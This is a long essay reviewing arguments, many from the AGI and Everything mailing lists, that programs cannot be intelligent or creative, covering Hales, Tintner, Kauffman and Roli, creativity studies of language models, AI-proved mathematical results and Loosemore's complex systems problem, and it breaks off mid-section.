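On 23 December 2008 Hales told the AGI list that the phrase "a model of general intelligence" is self-contradictory, because a machine that has general intelligence is not a model of it. He argued that anyone who builds an AGI out of models therefore needs a scientific reason to expect the model to behave like the original. Ed Porter, another member, had pointed to Thomas Serre's doctoral thesis, in which a simulation of part of the human visual system worked surprisingly well. Hales asked by what criteria it worked.

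Porter answered that by "human-level AGI" he meant a machine that could use language, understand what it sees, apply common sense and solve problems about as well as most people, by whatever method. It did not have to be an exact replica of a mind. Hales was right that nobody had shown a model could meet this standard. But on Porter's definition, builders can show it by testing the machine, without a theory of how models relate to reality.

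The two men disagreed about more than words, because Hales also expects programs to fail at the tasks, though both agreed that they were mostly arguing about words.

### The artificial scientist

Hales had already written a paper explaining why. In *An Empirical Framework for Objective Testing for P-Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2009), he takes scientific discovery as his test case. "P-consciousness", short for phenomenal consciousness, means subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red. Put together with his later writing, the argument runs roughly as follows:

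1. An AGI must be able to deal with the unknown, as a scientist does when discovering a law of nature.
2. The senses alone do not reveal what is out there. A photon causes the same chemical change in the retina whether it has crossed a room or a galaxy, and countless arrangements of the world would produce identical signals.
3. Scientists nevertheless find laws that hold for every observer. Something in the brain must connect them to the world beyond their senses, and Hales says it is conscious experience, such as the visual scene the brain constructs.
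4. A programmed machine has only the ambiguous signals and whatever its programmers supplied, so it cannot discover a law that is new to everyone.
5. An AGI therefore needs the physics that produces experience. Calculating that physics is not enough.

Step 2 is true and well known, but step 3 does not follow from it. Hales himself says that the brain constructs the visual scene using signals from the eyes, so any information the scene contains about the world must have come through the senses or already been in the brain. Brains cope with ambiguity by relying on assumptions from evolution and experience, and by moving about to check, and a machine could do the same. Hales writes that experience gives access to the outside world "by means unspecified", but those means are what he most needs to explain.

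He also notes that hallucinogenic drugs and schizophrenia damage people's ability to form scientific beliefs. That is good evidence that human scientists depend on experience, but it doesn't show that every possible scientist must.

For step 4, Hales relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. That average includes worlds with no regularities, where a human scientist would be as helpless as a program. The theorem applies to brains as much as to programs, so it cannot establish a difference between them.

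Hales proposed an experiment to settle the matter. A robot running low on power explores a room containing a hidden energy supply and should fail to unlock it. It then enters a second room, where objects repeatedly arrange themselves in the pattern of a knight's move in chess (one step, a right turn, then two steps). Each time they do, the robot receives a little energy. Back in the first room, to unlock the supply, it has to build the same pattern from completely different objects, placed against a marked corner of the box that holds the supply. The robot's designers must not know the rule in advance, and the time limit is set by people wearing equipment that restricts them to the robot's abilities.

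Hales would count as conscious any machine that passed the test, whatever was inside it. He added in *On the status of computationalism as a law of nature* (2011) that success by a programmed scientist would support the view he was attacking. This is to his credit, since it gives his opponents a way to prove him wrong. But a robot that passed would have shown only that it could learn an abstract rule and apply it elsewhere. If a programmed robot did that, it would be more natural to doubt step 3 than to conclude that the robot was conscious.

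The 2009 paper closes with a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that if someone told him precisely what a machine could not do, he could make a machine to do it. Hales would have asked him for an original scientific discovery, which nobody can specify precisely beforehand. In the 2011 paper he goes further and says that simulating a scientist requires already knowing everything, which would make the simulation pointless.

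However, a programmer only has to specify a way of searching for discoveries and checking them. By 2026 AI programs had proved mathematical results that their makers did not know. These proofs do not challenge steps 2 and 3, because mathematics does not depend on ambiguous signals from the senses, but they count against the idea that a program can produce only what somebody already knows.

### Anciaux's charge of circularity

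Hales argued his case on the Everything list, a forum for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. He defined computationalism, in effect, as the claim that a sufficiently detailed computed description of any natural thing is equivalent to the thing itself. He said he wanted to stop AGI researchers from wasting millions of dollars on it.

Quentin Anciaux replied that Hales had assumed his own conclusion, that AI cannot do science. Hales protested that he was using *reductio ad absurdum*, which assumes a claim and derives a contradiction from it. If computationalism were true, he argued, a computed scientist and a human one could never differ, but he thought they would differ in a world where computationalism was false. There, "informal systems" could fake all of the computed scientist's evidence, and it would never find out. By "informal" he meant both inconsistent and incomplete,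 in the sense of Gödel's theorem, and he held that the human brain is such a system.

Anciaux (2009), in *Can mind be a computation if physics is fundamental?*, identified this last claim as the hidden assumption. If computationalism is true, a human mind is a program with data and is not informal in Hales's sense. Hales therefore had to prove that brains are informal, but he only asserted it.

Anciaux's objection succeeds against this version of the argument. Hales also weakened his case by granting that a brilliant virtual reality could completely fool a human, because this makes humans and computed scientists alike in the respect in which he said they differ.

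Bruno Marchal, a Belgian logician on the list, agreed with Hales's conclusion but found his reasoning "not convincing at all". Marchal separated two claims that Hales treated as one, "I am a machine" and "the universe is a machine". He accepted that the second is false, but thought that rejecting the first requires supposing that the brain contains actual infinities, which he considered very implausible.

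### Simulated fires and simulated calculators

Hales's best-known comparison relies on the same confusion. In *The modern phlogiston*, Hales (2012) points out that a computer running a perfect model of fire does not burst into flames. Someone who flies from Melbourne to London in a flight simulator is still in Melbourne when they get out. On the Everything list, he had imagined an early human who paints flames on a rock, hangs meat over them and waits for it to cook.

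These examples refute computationalism as Hales defined it, because a single exception refutes a claim about every natural thing. But building an AGI requires only that the right computation would be intelligent, and fire is not evidence either way. In *Objections to Computationalism. A Short Survey*, Marcin Miłkowski argues that practically all the popular objections to the idea that brains process information rest on uncharitable or incorrect readings of it. The objection from fire seems to rest on such a reading too.

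A pocket calculator shows why the choice of example matters. Suppose a program simulates one in full detail, including its battery and every voltage in its chip. The simulated battery can't light a torch, but if someone enters 17 × 23, the simulation gives 391, which is a real answer they can use. A battery has to supply energy, and a description of energy is no substitute. The rest of the calculator only has to give the right output for each input, so any device that does this can replace it.

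Intelligence, understood as the ability to do intellectual tasks, is much more like the sum. The validity of a proof, the accuracy of a translation and the quality of a plan do not depend on whether a brain or a program produced them. Some tasks also require a body. A program cannot lift a box without motors, but it can work out which signals to send them. Hales's own example of flight illustrates this, since a flight simulator goes nowhere, but an autopilot connected to a real aircraft's controls can fly it to London.

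Members of the lists made similar points. One said in 2009 that if researchers created something that merely acted as if it had a mind, the money would be well spent. Another objected in 2019 that engineers had built burners and aeroplanes without simulating fire or birds. In his view, the computer itself is to the brain what the aeroplane is to the bird.

Consciousness may be different. If pain is a certain kind of electrical activity, a simulated brain might not feel it, just as a simulated fire gives off no heat. But the simulation would feel pain if pain depends only on how a system processes information. Nobody has settled which view is right, so Hales could be correct that a simulated brain would not be conscious. This would count against AGI only if a machine needs consciousness to be intelligent, and Hales's only support for that is his argument about the artificial scientist.

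### Can a computer model the chips?

In 2011 Hales told the Everything list that he was designing chips that would do what the brain does with "ZERO computing". Another member said that if anyone could accurately model the chips' behaviour, it was computable, and so was the behaviour of any brain built from them. He also asked at what point intelligence would disappear if surgeons replaced the parts of a brain one by one with chips that did the same job.

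Either answer to his first question is a problem for Hales. If a simulation of the chips would produce the same outputs as the chips, it could do every intellectual task that they could, and would be an AGI if they were. If its outputs would be worse, however detailed the model, the chips would have to use physics that no computer can calculate, which is Penrose's position and not Hales's. Hales had told the list that the Church–Turing thesis was "perfectly right but simply irrelevant". He also models the brain's fields himself, and in October 2025 he posted a waveform computed from the electric field around a single neuron.

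Hales could still argue that simulating a brain is too inefficient. Most brain models leave out the electric fields through which neurons may influence one another, and a model that included them all might be too slow to use. Chips that produced the fields directly could then be far more efficient. This is a sensible engineering argument, but it would show at most that simulating a brain is impossible in practice, and only if nobody found a more efficient program that did the same tasks in another way.

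### From brain fields to new chips

Much of Hales's later published work is about consciousness. *Fields or firings?*, a 2023 comparison of theories, credits him with coining the term "electromagnetic correlates of consciousness" in 2014.

 The phrase plays on "neural correlates of consciousness", the patterns of brain activity that accompany experience, and *Fields or firings?* contrasts the two approaches.

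Hales and Ericson (2022), in *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap*, start from the make-up of atoms. An atom's nucleus and electrons fill less than 1/15,000 of the space it occupies. Electromagnetic fields pervade the rest, and gravity is at least 16 orders of magnitude weaker. Hales and Ericson conclude that a brain is, for practical purposes, an electromagnetic field, and that every theory of consciousness therefore picks out some part of that field's activity. They do not say which part, and they leave machine consciousness for a separate discussion.

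They say that a car, a computer and a person's lunch are electromagnetic field objects too. A brain must therefore differ in the particular form its fields take, and their argument from atoms does not show that a computer's fields could never take a suitable form, still less that a computer could not be intelligent. *Conscious simultaneity with continuous motion*, published in May 2026, criticises Hales's theory on different grounds. It interprets the theory's relevant field effects as brief, local and uncoordinated, and says their "informational role is unspecified". This criticism concerns consciousness, but it also matters for intelligence, because a field can help someone solve a problem only if it affects how the brain handles information.

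*The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence* describes inorganic brain tissue that would produce electric and magnetic fields like those of living cells, without a program or an abstract model of the brain. A large enough version should give off signals like those doctors record from the scalp. The design drew on an earlier computer study of the brain's fields, and prototype results were still to come. In a 2022 email, Hales said that refuting his argument now required experiments, and that general-purpose computers alone could not settle the matter.

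Hales's stated aim, in his late 2025 profile, was to build machines that "learn and handle novelty in the manner of natural intelligence", which concerns ability. Johnjoe McFadden of the University of Surrey connects ability with experience in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (2025). He proposes that neurons compute unconsciously, much as digital circuits do, while the brain's electromagnetic field does a second kind of computing. He presents field-based computers as a route to both AGI and conscious AI. Even if that route works, digital computers might still reach AGI by another.

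A working chip would not prove Hales right either, since a program might do equally well. Researchers would need to give the chip and a detailed simulation of it the same unfamiliar problems, such as the knight's-move test, with enough time for the simulation to finish. Hales would have the evidence he now lacks if the chip kept succeeding where the simulation failed and nobody could trace the failures to errors in the model.

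## Mike Tintner's argument that creativity cannot be programmed

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She thought such an engine might one day compose elaborate music, but wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do what people knew how to order it to do, but could not anticipate mathematical truths. Turing included her remark among the nine objections he discussed in 1950, and people have repeated versions of it ever since.

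Mike Tintner was the main defender on the AGI list of the argument that creativity cannot be programmed. While Hales denied that a program could discover a law of nature, Tintner denied that one could create anything. He counted many activities as creation, including holding a conversation and working out what to eat when the fridge is empty. His argument depends on what a program is, not on the physics of the brain.

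### Mazes and messes

In January 2008 Tintner told the list that a program is a prior set of instructions, like a precise itinerary. He thought minds work instead by "free composition", making up the journey as they go. In his example, a hungry person with no itinerary already in their brain walks to the fridge, and only on finding nothing suitable thinks of asking someone, cooking an unfamiliar dish or going to a restaurant.

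Later that year he told AGI researchers that their programs all solve problems by testing a set of options and carrying the best ones forward, and he asked who defines the set. The rules define it in chess. But Goertzel's software agents had to learn to walk up to a ball in a virtual world and pick it up, and there is no natural list of all the ways to do that. Tintner called a problem like chess a maze and a problem without a definable set of options a mess, and he linked to a Jackson Pollock painting to illustrate a mess. In December he told a member named Robert that solving problems across several domains is not truly creative if the domains are known beforehand, because a creative solver has to search for the right ones.

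Tintner argues that programs cannot solve real problems because they choose from a set of options that somebody has to define in advance, and real problems come without such a set. The weak point is the claim that somebody has to define the options in advance, since a program can generate new ones when the old ones fail, much as the hungry person does. Loosemore made a similar reply that January. He said that a program may determine only how a computer learns about the world, and that what the computer then does can depend on so many factors that nobody can say exactly why it did it. He thought such a computer would be creative in the same way that a few billion neurons are.

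Goertzel asked Tintner whether a computer simulation of a human brain, which would certainly be a program, would be uncreative too. Tintner restated what he meant by a program and did not mention the simulated brain. He also discussed genetic algorithms, which produce solutions by mixing and mutating earlier ones and keeping the best. He said that if they surprise anyone, it is only because the programmer could not think through the consequences of the instructions.

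By October 2008 Tintner was complaining that nobody on the list would discuss creative problems, and he challenged Goertzel to say when he had ever addressed one. Goertzel pointed to his 1997 book *From Complexity to Creativity*, which compares creative thought to a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates ideas, together with a memory that spreads them by analogy. He added that Tintner seemed to expect a detailed explanation of how an AGI would reach a particular creative idea, which nobody can give for a human either. He said the deliberate, conscious parts of thinking are easy to describe step by step, but creativity is mostly unconscious and involves many processes at once.

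That fairly answers a demand for explanation, but it did not give Tintner a program that had created something. In October 2012 he was still asking the list for one example of a new element that an algorithm had produced. Aaron Hosford, a programmer who also wrote songs, replied that he composed by fiddling with a guitar until something interesting came out, then working out what he had done and building on it. Hosford thought none of this would be especially hard to program except the sense of what sounds good.

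Tintner answered with the example of two words, "cat" and "bear". A cat can stand on a bear, cuddle it, punch it, carry it or be bigger than it, and the list is endless. He argued that no program could handle the possible combinations of even two or three concepts, and predicted that no algorithm would ever hold a real conversation. Chatbots now do both routinely. A language model builds each sentence by choosing one item after another from a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, so nobody has to list the sentences in advance. Tintner's prediction followed directly from his claim that somebody must define the options, so its failure counts against his argument.

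### Boiling water and radical novelty

Tintner could still say that a chatbot only rearranges words that people have given it. This objection relies on the idea of radical novelty, something new that is supposedly more than a recombination of existing elements plus chance. Goertzel discussed the idea in *Can Computers Be Creative?* (2012), a dialogue between A, who doubts that computers can create, and B, who thinks they can. He wrote that Tintner had recently taken A's position on the list, while nearly everyone else had taken B's.

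A first claims that programs only recombine their inputs. B replies that chess programs make moves people would call creative in a human player. A says that no program will invent a new game or a new genre of music, and that people have to set a computer's goals, whereas humans create on their own initiative. B answers that a child who grew up without any human culture would not compose music or play chess either. A then appeals to radical novelty.

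B asks whether creativity needs anything beyond combination and occasional randomness. He says evolution used these to produce the eye and the dolphin's sonar, helped by the way matter organises itself. A suggests that the physical world contains a creativity that digital computers lack. B points out that no current theory of physics supports this, which is why Penrose has to appeal to a future one.

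The dialogue's central argument is that radical novelty depends on the observer. Suppose an observer O has a language for describing a system. The system shows radical novelty relative to O if it does something that O can describe more easily after adding new words or rules to that language. For example, O might adequately describe a pot of water warming on a stove until it boils, when O needs a word for bubbles. A second observer, O1, tracks every particle in the pot as closely as physics allows and knows the laws that govern them, so O1 predicted the boiling and needs no new words. B argues that nobody could ever show that a system would surprise every possible observer.

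A says that someone could, at least hypothetically, predict everything a given computer does, but doubts that anyone could do so for a brain. B suspects that this doubt comes from how creativity feels. The conscious mind can hold only about seven items at once and sees very little of what the rest of the mind is doing, so ideas seem to come from nowhere. Someone who could see the whole brain might find nothing radically new in them.

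This is a good answer to the claim that brains have a kind of novelty that computers lack. Tintner had dismissed the surprises of genetic algorithms as consequences the programmer failed to foresee, but human ideas may also be unforeseen consequences of the state of a brain.

But it does not show that computers can be creative. The boiling water is radically new to O, but nobody thinks the water is creative. Tintner wanted to see something new that a program had made, and Goertzel offered an argument about what observers can know, so to that extent he changed the subject. B comes closer to an answer near the end, when he describes a mind that varies and combines its ideas, generalises them into more abstract ones, and then varies and combines those too. Most of the results are rubbish, and the difficulty is doing this with limited computing power. In 2012 this was a plan for OpenCog, which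 had yet to produce such a mind. B admits that neither side has a conclusive argument.

### Uses that nobody can list

During the arguments of October 2008, someone urged others on the list to read *Reinventing the Sacred*, a new book by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. Kauffman later developed an argument much like Tintner's, but stronger, with the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologist Johannes Jaeger. It relies on the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, something that an object or place allows an animal to do, as a step allows climbing.

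Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, ask how many uses a screwdriver has. People can use one to drive screws, open a tin of paint or wedge a door shut, or they can tie it to a stick and spear a fish. Kauffman and Roli call the number of uses indefinite, meaning that nobody can state it or even establish that it is infinite. Nobody could have used a screwdriver to short-circuit a wire in 1265, and nobody knows what uses people will find in the next thousand years. Nor can anyone deduce one use of an object from another. For example, someone who uses an engine block as a paperweight cannot infer that its corners will crack coconuts.

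Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, turn this into an argument against AGI:

1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things, as people do when they plug a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape.
2. Nobody can list the possible uses of an object in advance, and no use follows logically from the others.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from categories and rules that it already has, so all it can do is recombine them.
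4. An algorithm therefore cannot find a truly new use.
5. So no system that is equivalent to a Turing machine can be a true AGI.

They compare a program's world to a box of LEGO bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways, but only those the bricks allow. Once someone adds sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can define the possibilities beforehand. They limit their conclusion to the "current algorithmic frame" of AI research and leave open the possibility of machines made from living cells. Their claim is therefore one of method-relative impossibility, though the method covers all digital computing.

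Step 2 is true, but it is equally true of people, who find new uses for a screwdriver without being able to list them all. A program does not need a complete list to succeed in many cases either, just as it can solve many cases of the halting problem without solving all of them. The lack of a list also does not by itself support Kauffman and Roli's stronger claim that set theory cannot apply to new uses at all. The programs that run forever form a well-defined set, even though no algorithm can list them all.

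The argument therefore depends on step 3. A robot's motors accept a limited range of commands, and anything the robot does with an engine block will be a sequence of those commands. Its designers can specify the commands without having thought of coconuts. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI let programs play hide-and-seek millions of times in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. When the hiders began locking the ramps in place, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter, which the researchers had not expected.

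Roli and colleagues have a reply to cases like this. They argue that the digital organisms that evolve in the program Avida exploit "new" food sources only because the set-up had already made those sources edible. Riding on boxes was likewise implicit in the rules of the simulated world. But using an engine block to crack coconuts was also implicit in the block's shape and hardness, and they count that as a new use when a person discovers it. If a discovery doesn't count because it was implicit in the way the world works, human discoveries don't count either.

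They also imagine a robot in the real world that wants to open a coconut and has only an engine block. Moving at random, it might learn that the block is hard and sharp, but not that this matters. Opening the coconut may take several steps, and the robot would have no way to tell that it was getting closer, so success would be "blind luck over some unknown time scale". This is a fair description of pure trial and error, but it makes the task slow rather than impossible. A robot that had already broken other things on hard edges would also not have to rely on luck alone.

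The argument about uses rests on another about goals. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, so some things matter to it. Roli and colleagues say that nothing matters to an algorithm, so it cannot tell what is worth noticing. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) lists this first among three fundamental differences between living and algorithmic systems. *Naturalizing relevance realization* develops the idea, arguing that no algorithm can completely capture how organisms pick out what is relevant to them.

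That may be right about wanting, but it is possible to do a task without wanting its result. Roli and colleagues include choosing one's own goals in their definition of general intelligence, so a machine that did everything people asked of it would still not qualify. If AGI means the ability to do the intellectual tasks that humans do, a machine could do most of them using goals that people gave it, though it is not clear that it could decide what is worth researching this way.

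They also say that an AI program's outputs are determined entirely by its inputs, not by its own history. In *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a short online discussion, one reader objected that language models have gigabytes of such history in their weights from training, and that the paper seemed to be using an obscure phrase for memory. The objection seems correct, because the weights depend on the data the model was trained on, much as the connections in a brain depend on past experience.

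Roli and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument that they call quite serious. Perhaps no evidence could distinguish a real agent from a sophisticated algorithm that imitates one, in which case their argument "may be of no practical importance". They answer that their account explains living things better, and it may. But the imitation would satisfy anyone who only wants to know whether a machine could do the work.

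### What would count as creative

Tintner never said what a program would have to produce to prove him wrong. When Jim Bromer told him in 2012 that he was relying on a primitive definition of an algorithm, Tintner dismissed definitions as a last resort for people who don't want to get anywhere. Without a definition, he could reject any example as a mere rearrangement of old elements, and he took the lack of accepted examples as evidence for his view.

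Tintner's opponents could be just as hard to refute. Mike Archbold told him that anything that appears creative is creative, as long as nobody has spotted the trick. By that standard, a programmer succeeds whenever a program impresses somebody. Goertzel had been right to call the special quality of human creativity ill-defined, but members of the list had no agreed definition of ordinary creativity either. Neither side could be proved wrong, so nobody had much reason to change their mind.

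John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had already proposed in *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999) to judge the creativity of a solution regardless of who found it. He considered a solution creative if it involves concepts that are absent from both the statement of the problem and the general knowledge surrounding it.

A well-known puzzle illustrates the idea. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a plain 8 by 8 board, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. Trying out arrangements never produces a solution. Colour is not part of the puzzle, but colouring the squares alternately black and white, as on a chessboard, shows why. Every domino covers one square of each colour, while the two missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour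 and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can never cover the board.

Yudkowsky proposed a different criterion in a November 2008 essay on what he called lawful creativity. He argued that a creative idea ranks high in someone's preferences but low in the order in which they would have searched. Before anyone had thought of engines, burning fuel inside a buggy would have looked like a way to destroy it. The internal combustion engine was creative because it made the vehicle move. If the buggy had just exploded, nobody would have admired the inventor for breaking the rules. A creative act can violate almost any expectation, but it still has to solve the problem.

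This is close to the opposite of Tintner's view. A mess may lack a set of options, but it still has a goal, since the person at the fridge wants to eat. A program that can recognise a good result and search in unlikely places could therefore be creative. Yudkowsky's criterion also excludes Goertzel's boiling water, which surprises O without solving anything. But it gives little guidance on how to search well, which was the real difficulty behind Tintner's question about options. It is also much easier to apply in engineering or mathematics than in art, where people disagree about what counts as success.

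### People and models under the same judges

Psychologists usually define a creative idea as novel and useful, and ask people to rate ideas on both qualities. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, used this method to compare 341 ideas from 114 human teams with 4,541 ideas from teams of language models. The teams had three or six members and worked on six problems, including plastic waste, staff turnover and a deliberately silly one about singing in the shower. Five human judges rated the ideas without knowing where they came from, and the researchers multiplied novelty by usefulness to get a creativity score.

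| Average rating | Model teams | Human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.532 | 0.309 |
| Usefulness | 0.583 | 0.569 |
| Creativity | 0.297 | 0.151 |

The difference in creativity was 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. Nearly all of it came from novelty, the quality that programs supposedly lack, while the small difference in usefulness could easily be due to chance. Single models also scored higher than the human teams, with averages from 0.253 to 0.306. None of the models named in these comparisons was new by 2026. The best idea from a model scored 0.77 and the best from a human team 0.48, but the averages are the better comparison because the models had about thirteen times as many attempts.

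One highly rated discussion among models began with economic incentives for reducing plastic waste and moved through blockchain and biotechnology to living organisms. Tintner had said that a creative solver must search for the right domains, and what the models did seems close to that. He could object that the models had read about all those domains, but many of the people presumably had too. A more serious limitation is that the judges rated proposals, which can seem novel and useful on paper but fail when tried.

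Ideas can also be rated highly on average and still lack variety. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) argue that differences between people produce a collective creativity that models can neither simulate nor sustain. If so, a society that got all its ideas from a few models might end up with fewer kinds of idea, even if each one was good. That would be an important loss, but the argument differs from Tintner's, because a single person also lacks the diversity of a crowd.

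Models do much worse on a test that closely resembles Kauffman's examples. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models about 14,000 practical problems, each with a set of objects and a description of their parts. A model had to choose an object, identify the part that would help and explain how to use it, such as opening a sealed box with the rigid tip of a key. On average, the models chose the right object 51% of the time, but both the right object and the right part only 19% of the time. They did worse when the correct use was rare. GPT-5.2, the strongest general reasoner among them, scored 18%, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B scored 26%.

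These results suggest that a model that reasons well is not necessarily good at finding unusual uses. The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same problems. The test also accepts only one answer to each problem, so a model that thought of a different good use would lose marks. Qian and colleagues built the problems around more than 150,000 uses that they had compiled with the help of a language model. Kauffman argues that such a list can never be complete, so this is a better test of finding a known unusual use than of inventing a new one.

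### New mathematics

Mathematics avoids some of these difficulties. A proof is right or wrong whatever the judges think of it, and nobody can have copied the answer to a question that was still open. Roli and colleagues also expected algorithms to fall short in mathematics. They cite Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem and described his work as stumbling around a series of dark rooms until he found each light switch. They say the insight at each switch "is not algorithmic".

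AI's greatest mathematical successes as of August 2026 had come on questions posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind hundreds of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In an early case, from January, Kevin Barreto gave one of these problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and to Aristotle, a system from Harmonic that writes proofs a computer can check.

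The problem concerns factorials, where *n*! means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Erdős asked, in effect, whether *a*!*b*! can divide *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)! infinitely often when *a* and *b* are both sizeable fractions of *n* and their sum exceeds *n* by more than a certain multiple of log *n*. The AI systems proved that it can. In outline, the proof runs:

1. Set *n* = 2*m*, *a* = *m* and *b* = *m* + *k*, so that *k* is the excess. Write C(*x*, *y*) for the number of ways to choose *y* things from *x*. The condition now becomes that C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*). This works for *m* = 5 and *k* = 2, because 21 divides 252. It fails for *m* = 4 and *k* = 2, because 15 does not divide 70.
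2. Take one prime number *p* at a time. By a theorem that Ernst Kummer proved in 1852, *p* divides C(2*m*, *m*) once for every carry when *m* is added to itself in base *p*. In base 2, for example, 5 is 101. Adding 101 to itself produces two carries, and 252 can indeed be halved exactly twice.
3. The prime *p* divides C(*m* + *k*, *k*) no more often than it divides some single number between *m* + 1 and *m* + *k*. So it is enough to find an *m* with at least that many carries for every prime.
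4. Primes larger than 2*k* never cause trouble. If such a prime divides one of those numbers *j* times, the last *j* digits of *m* in base *p* are all large enough to produce a carry.
5. For smaller primes, doubling a typical *m* produces a carry at about half of its digits, whereas high powers of *p* rarely divide any of the *k* numbers. Counting the exceptions shows that there are too few to rule out every *m* in a long enough range, so a suitable *m* exists.

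These systems proved a mathematical truth that nobody had proved before, whereas Lovelace's engine could not anticipate such truths. Whether they were creative depends on the criterion. The proof uses carries, which appear nowhere in the question. That is promising on McCarthy's definition, but Kummer's theorem is part of the general knowledge surrounding the question. Erdős and Carl Pomerance had also used a similar strategy on related questions. The proof skilfully recombines known ideas, as many human proofs do.

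In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than half a century. The conjecture is that in any network of points and links that stays in one piece when any single link is removed, one can choose a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called the conjecture well known and found the proof surprisingly short. This fits Yudkowsky's criterion very well, because mathematicians wanted the result and had missed a short proof despite decades of searching.

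OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September is far more famous but harder to interpret. Its AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Brumfiel (2026) found that mathematicians were learning little from the solution. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, asks what counts as an AI discovery, given the earlier human research. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the central idea came from people, and this proof is weaker evidence of machine creativity than the cycle double cover result.

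All of these problems are messes in one respect, since nobody could list the possible proofs beforehand. But each came with an exact question and a strict test of success, and most real problems have neither. Someone starting a research project has to decide which questions are worth asking, and often has no sure way to tell whether the results matter. Proving somebody else's conjecture shows little about whether a program can choose its own questions or judge which results matter.

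To that extent, Tintner's distinction between mazes and messes still holds, but it does not support his conclusion that programs cannot do such work at all. A program that creates by generating ideas and keeping the best ones needs a way to identify the best, and Hosford, the songwriter, had expected that part to be hard.

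## Richard Loosemore's complex systems problem

Unlike Tintner, Richard Loosemore thought a computer program could be creative, but he thought the people trying to build an AGI were designing it the wrong way. In this debate, a complex system has many interacting parts, and nobody can derive its overall behaviour by analysing the rules those parts follow. Loosemore, a physicist who also worked on theories of human cognition, argued that if intelligence is a complex system, the usual ways of designing an AGI will fail. He called this the complex systems problem.

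Loosemore set out the argument on SL4 in September 2005, turned it into a paper for a 2006 workshop and was still defending it on the AGI list in 2008. Some readers thought he was calling AGI impossible, but he had already asked himself on SL4 whether he meant that nobody could build one, and answered "NO!" He believed that some approaches could not produce AGI but that others would. This is a much weaker claim than Landgrebe and Smith's argument that the brain cannot be modelled.

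### Gliders

Loosemore's main example was Conway's Game of Life. Each square of an endless grid is a cell that is either alive or dead, and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. All the cells change together, by three rules:

1. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
2. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
3. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

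A cell's fate depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, so a table with 2^9 = 512 entries contains everything there is to know about how the game works. Here is what happens to one small pattern, with # for a live cell:

```
Start    Step 1   Step 2   Step 3   Step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
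....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

In the first step, the top cell and the left-hand cell of the bottom row have only one live neighbour each, so they die. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours and come alive, one just above that left-hand cell and one below the middle of the row. The other three cells survive. Each later step also removes two cells and adds two. After four steps the original shape is back, one square lower and one square to the right. On an otherwise empty grid, it will travel in that direction forever.

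Players call this pattern a glider. Nothing in the rules refers to gliders, shapes or movement, and no cell moves. But the rules do determine what a glider does, and anyone can check this by hand, so a glider is easy to explain once somebody has found one.

Loosemore had harder tasks in mind. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems* he asked for equations that would derive descriptions of all the regular forms in the game from its rules, including the "glider guns" that fire off streams of gliders. He was sure that no such equations exist. On the AGI list in October 2007 he put more weight on the reverse task, in which Conway would first write down the patterns he wanted and then look for rules that would generate them. Newton could work back from elliptical orbits to a law of gravity because compact mathematics connects the two. Loosemore thought nothing of the kind connects Life's patterns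 to its rules, so Conway could only have tried one set of rules after another. AGI designers are in the same position, since they know how they want the machine to behave and need to find parts that produce that behavior.

A list member named Josh objected that people can predict the patterns by running many simulations. Loosemore replied that this does not help anyone to work backwards. He was right, but enthusiasts who had found gliders and glider guns by experiment went on to use them as components, and eventually built working computers inside the game. They could do this without an equation linking the rules to the patterns because they had a good stock of patterns that behaved reliably.

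### Yudkowsky asks for one prediction

In 2005 Loosemore was arguing mainly against Yudkowsky, who took probability theory as his standard of good reasoning. A Bayesian reasoner holds each belief with some degree of confidence and adjusts that confidence by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky wanted to understand exactly how an AI would work before building it, to be sure it would stay friendly to people.

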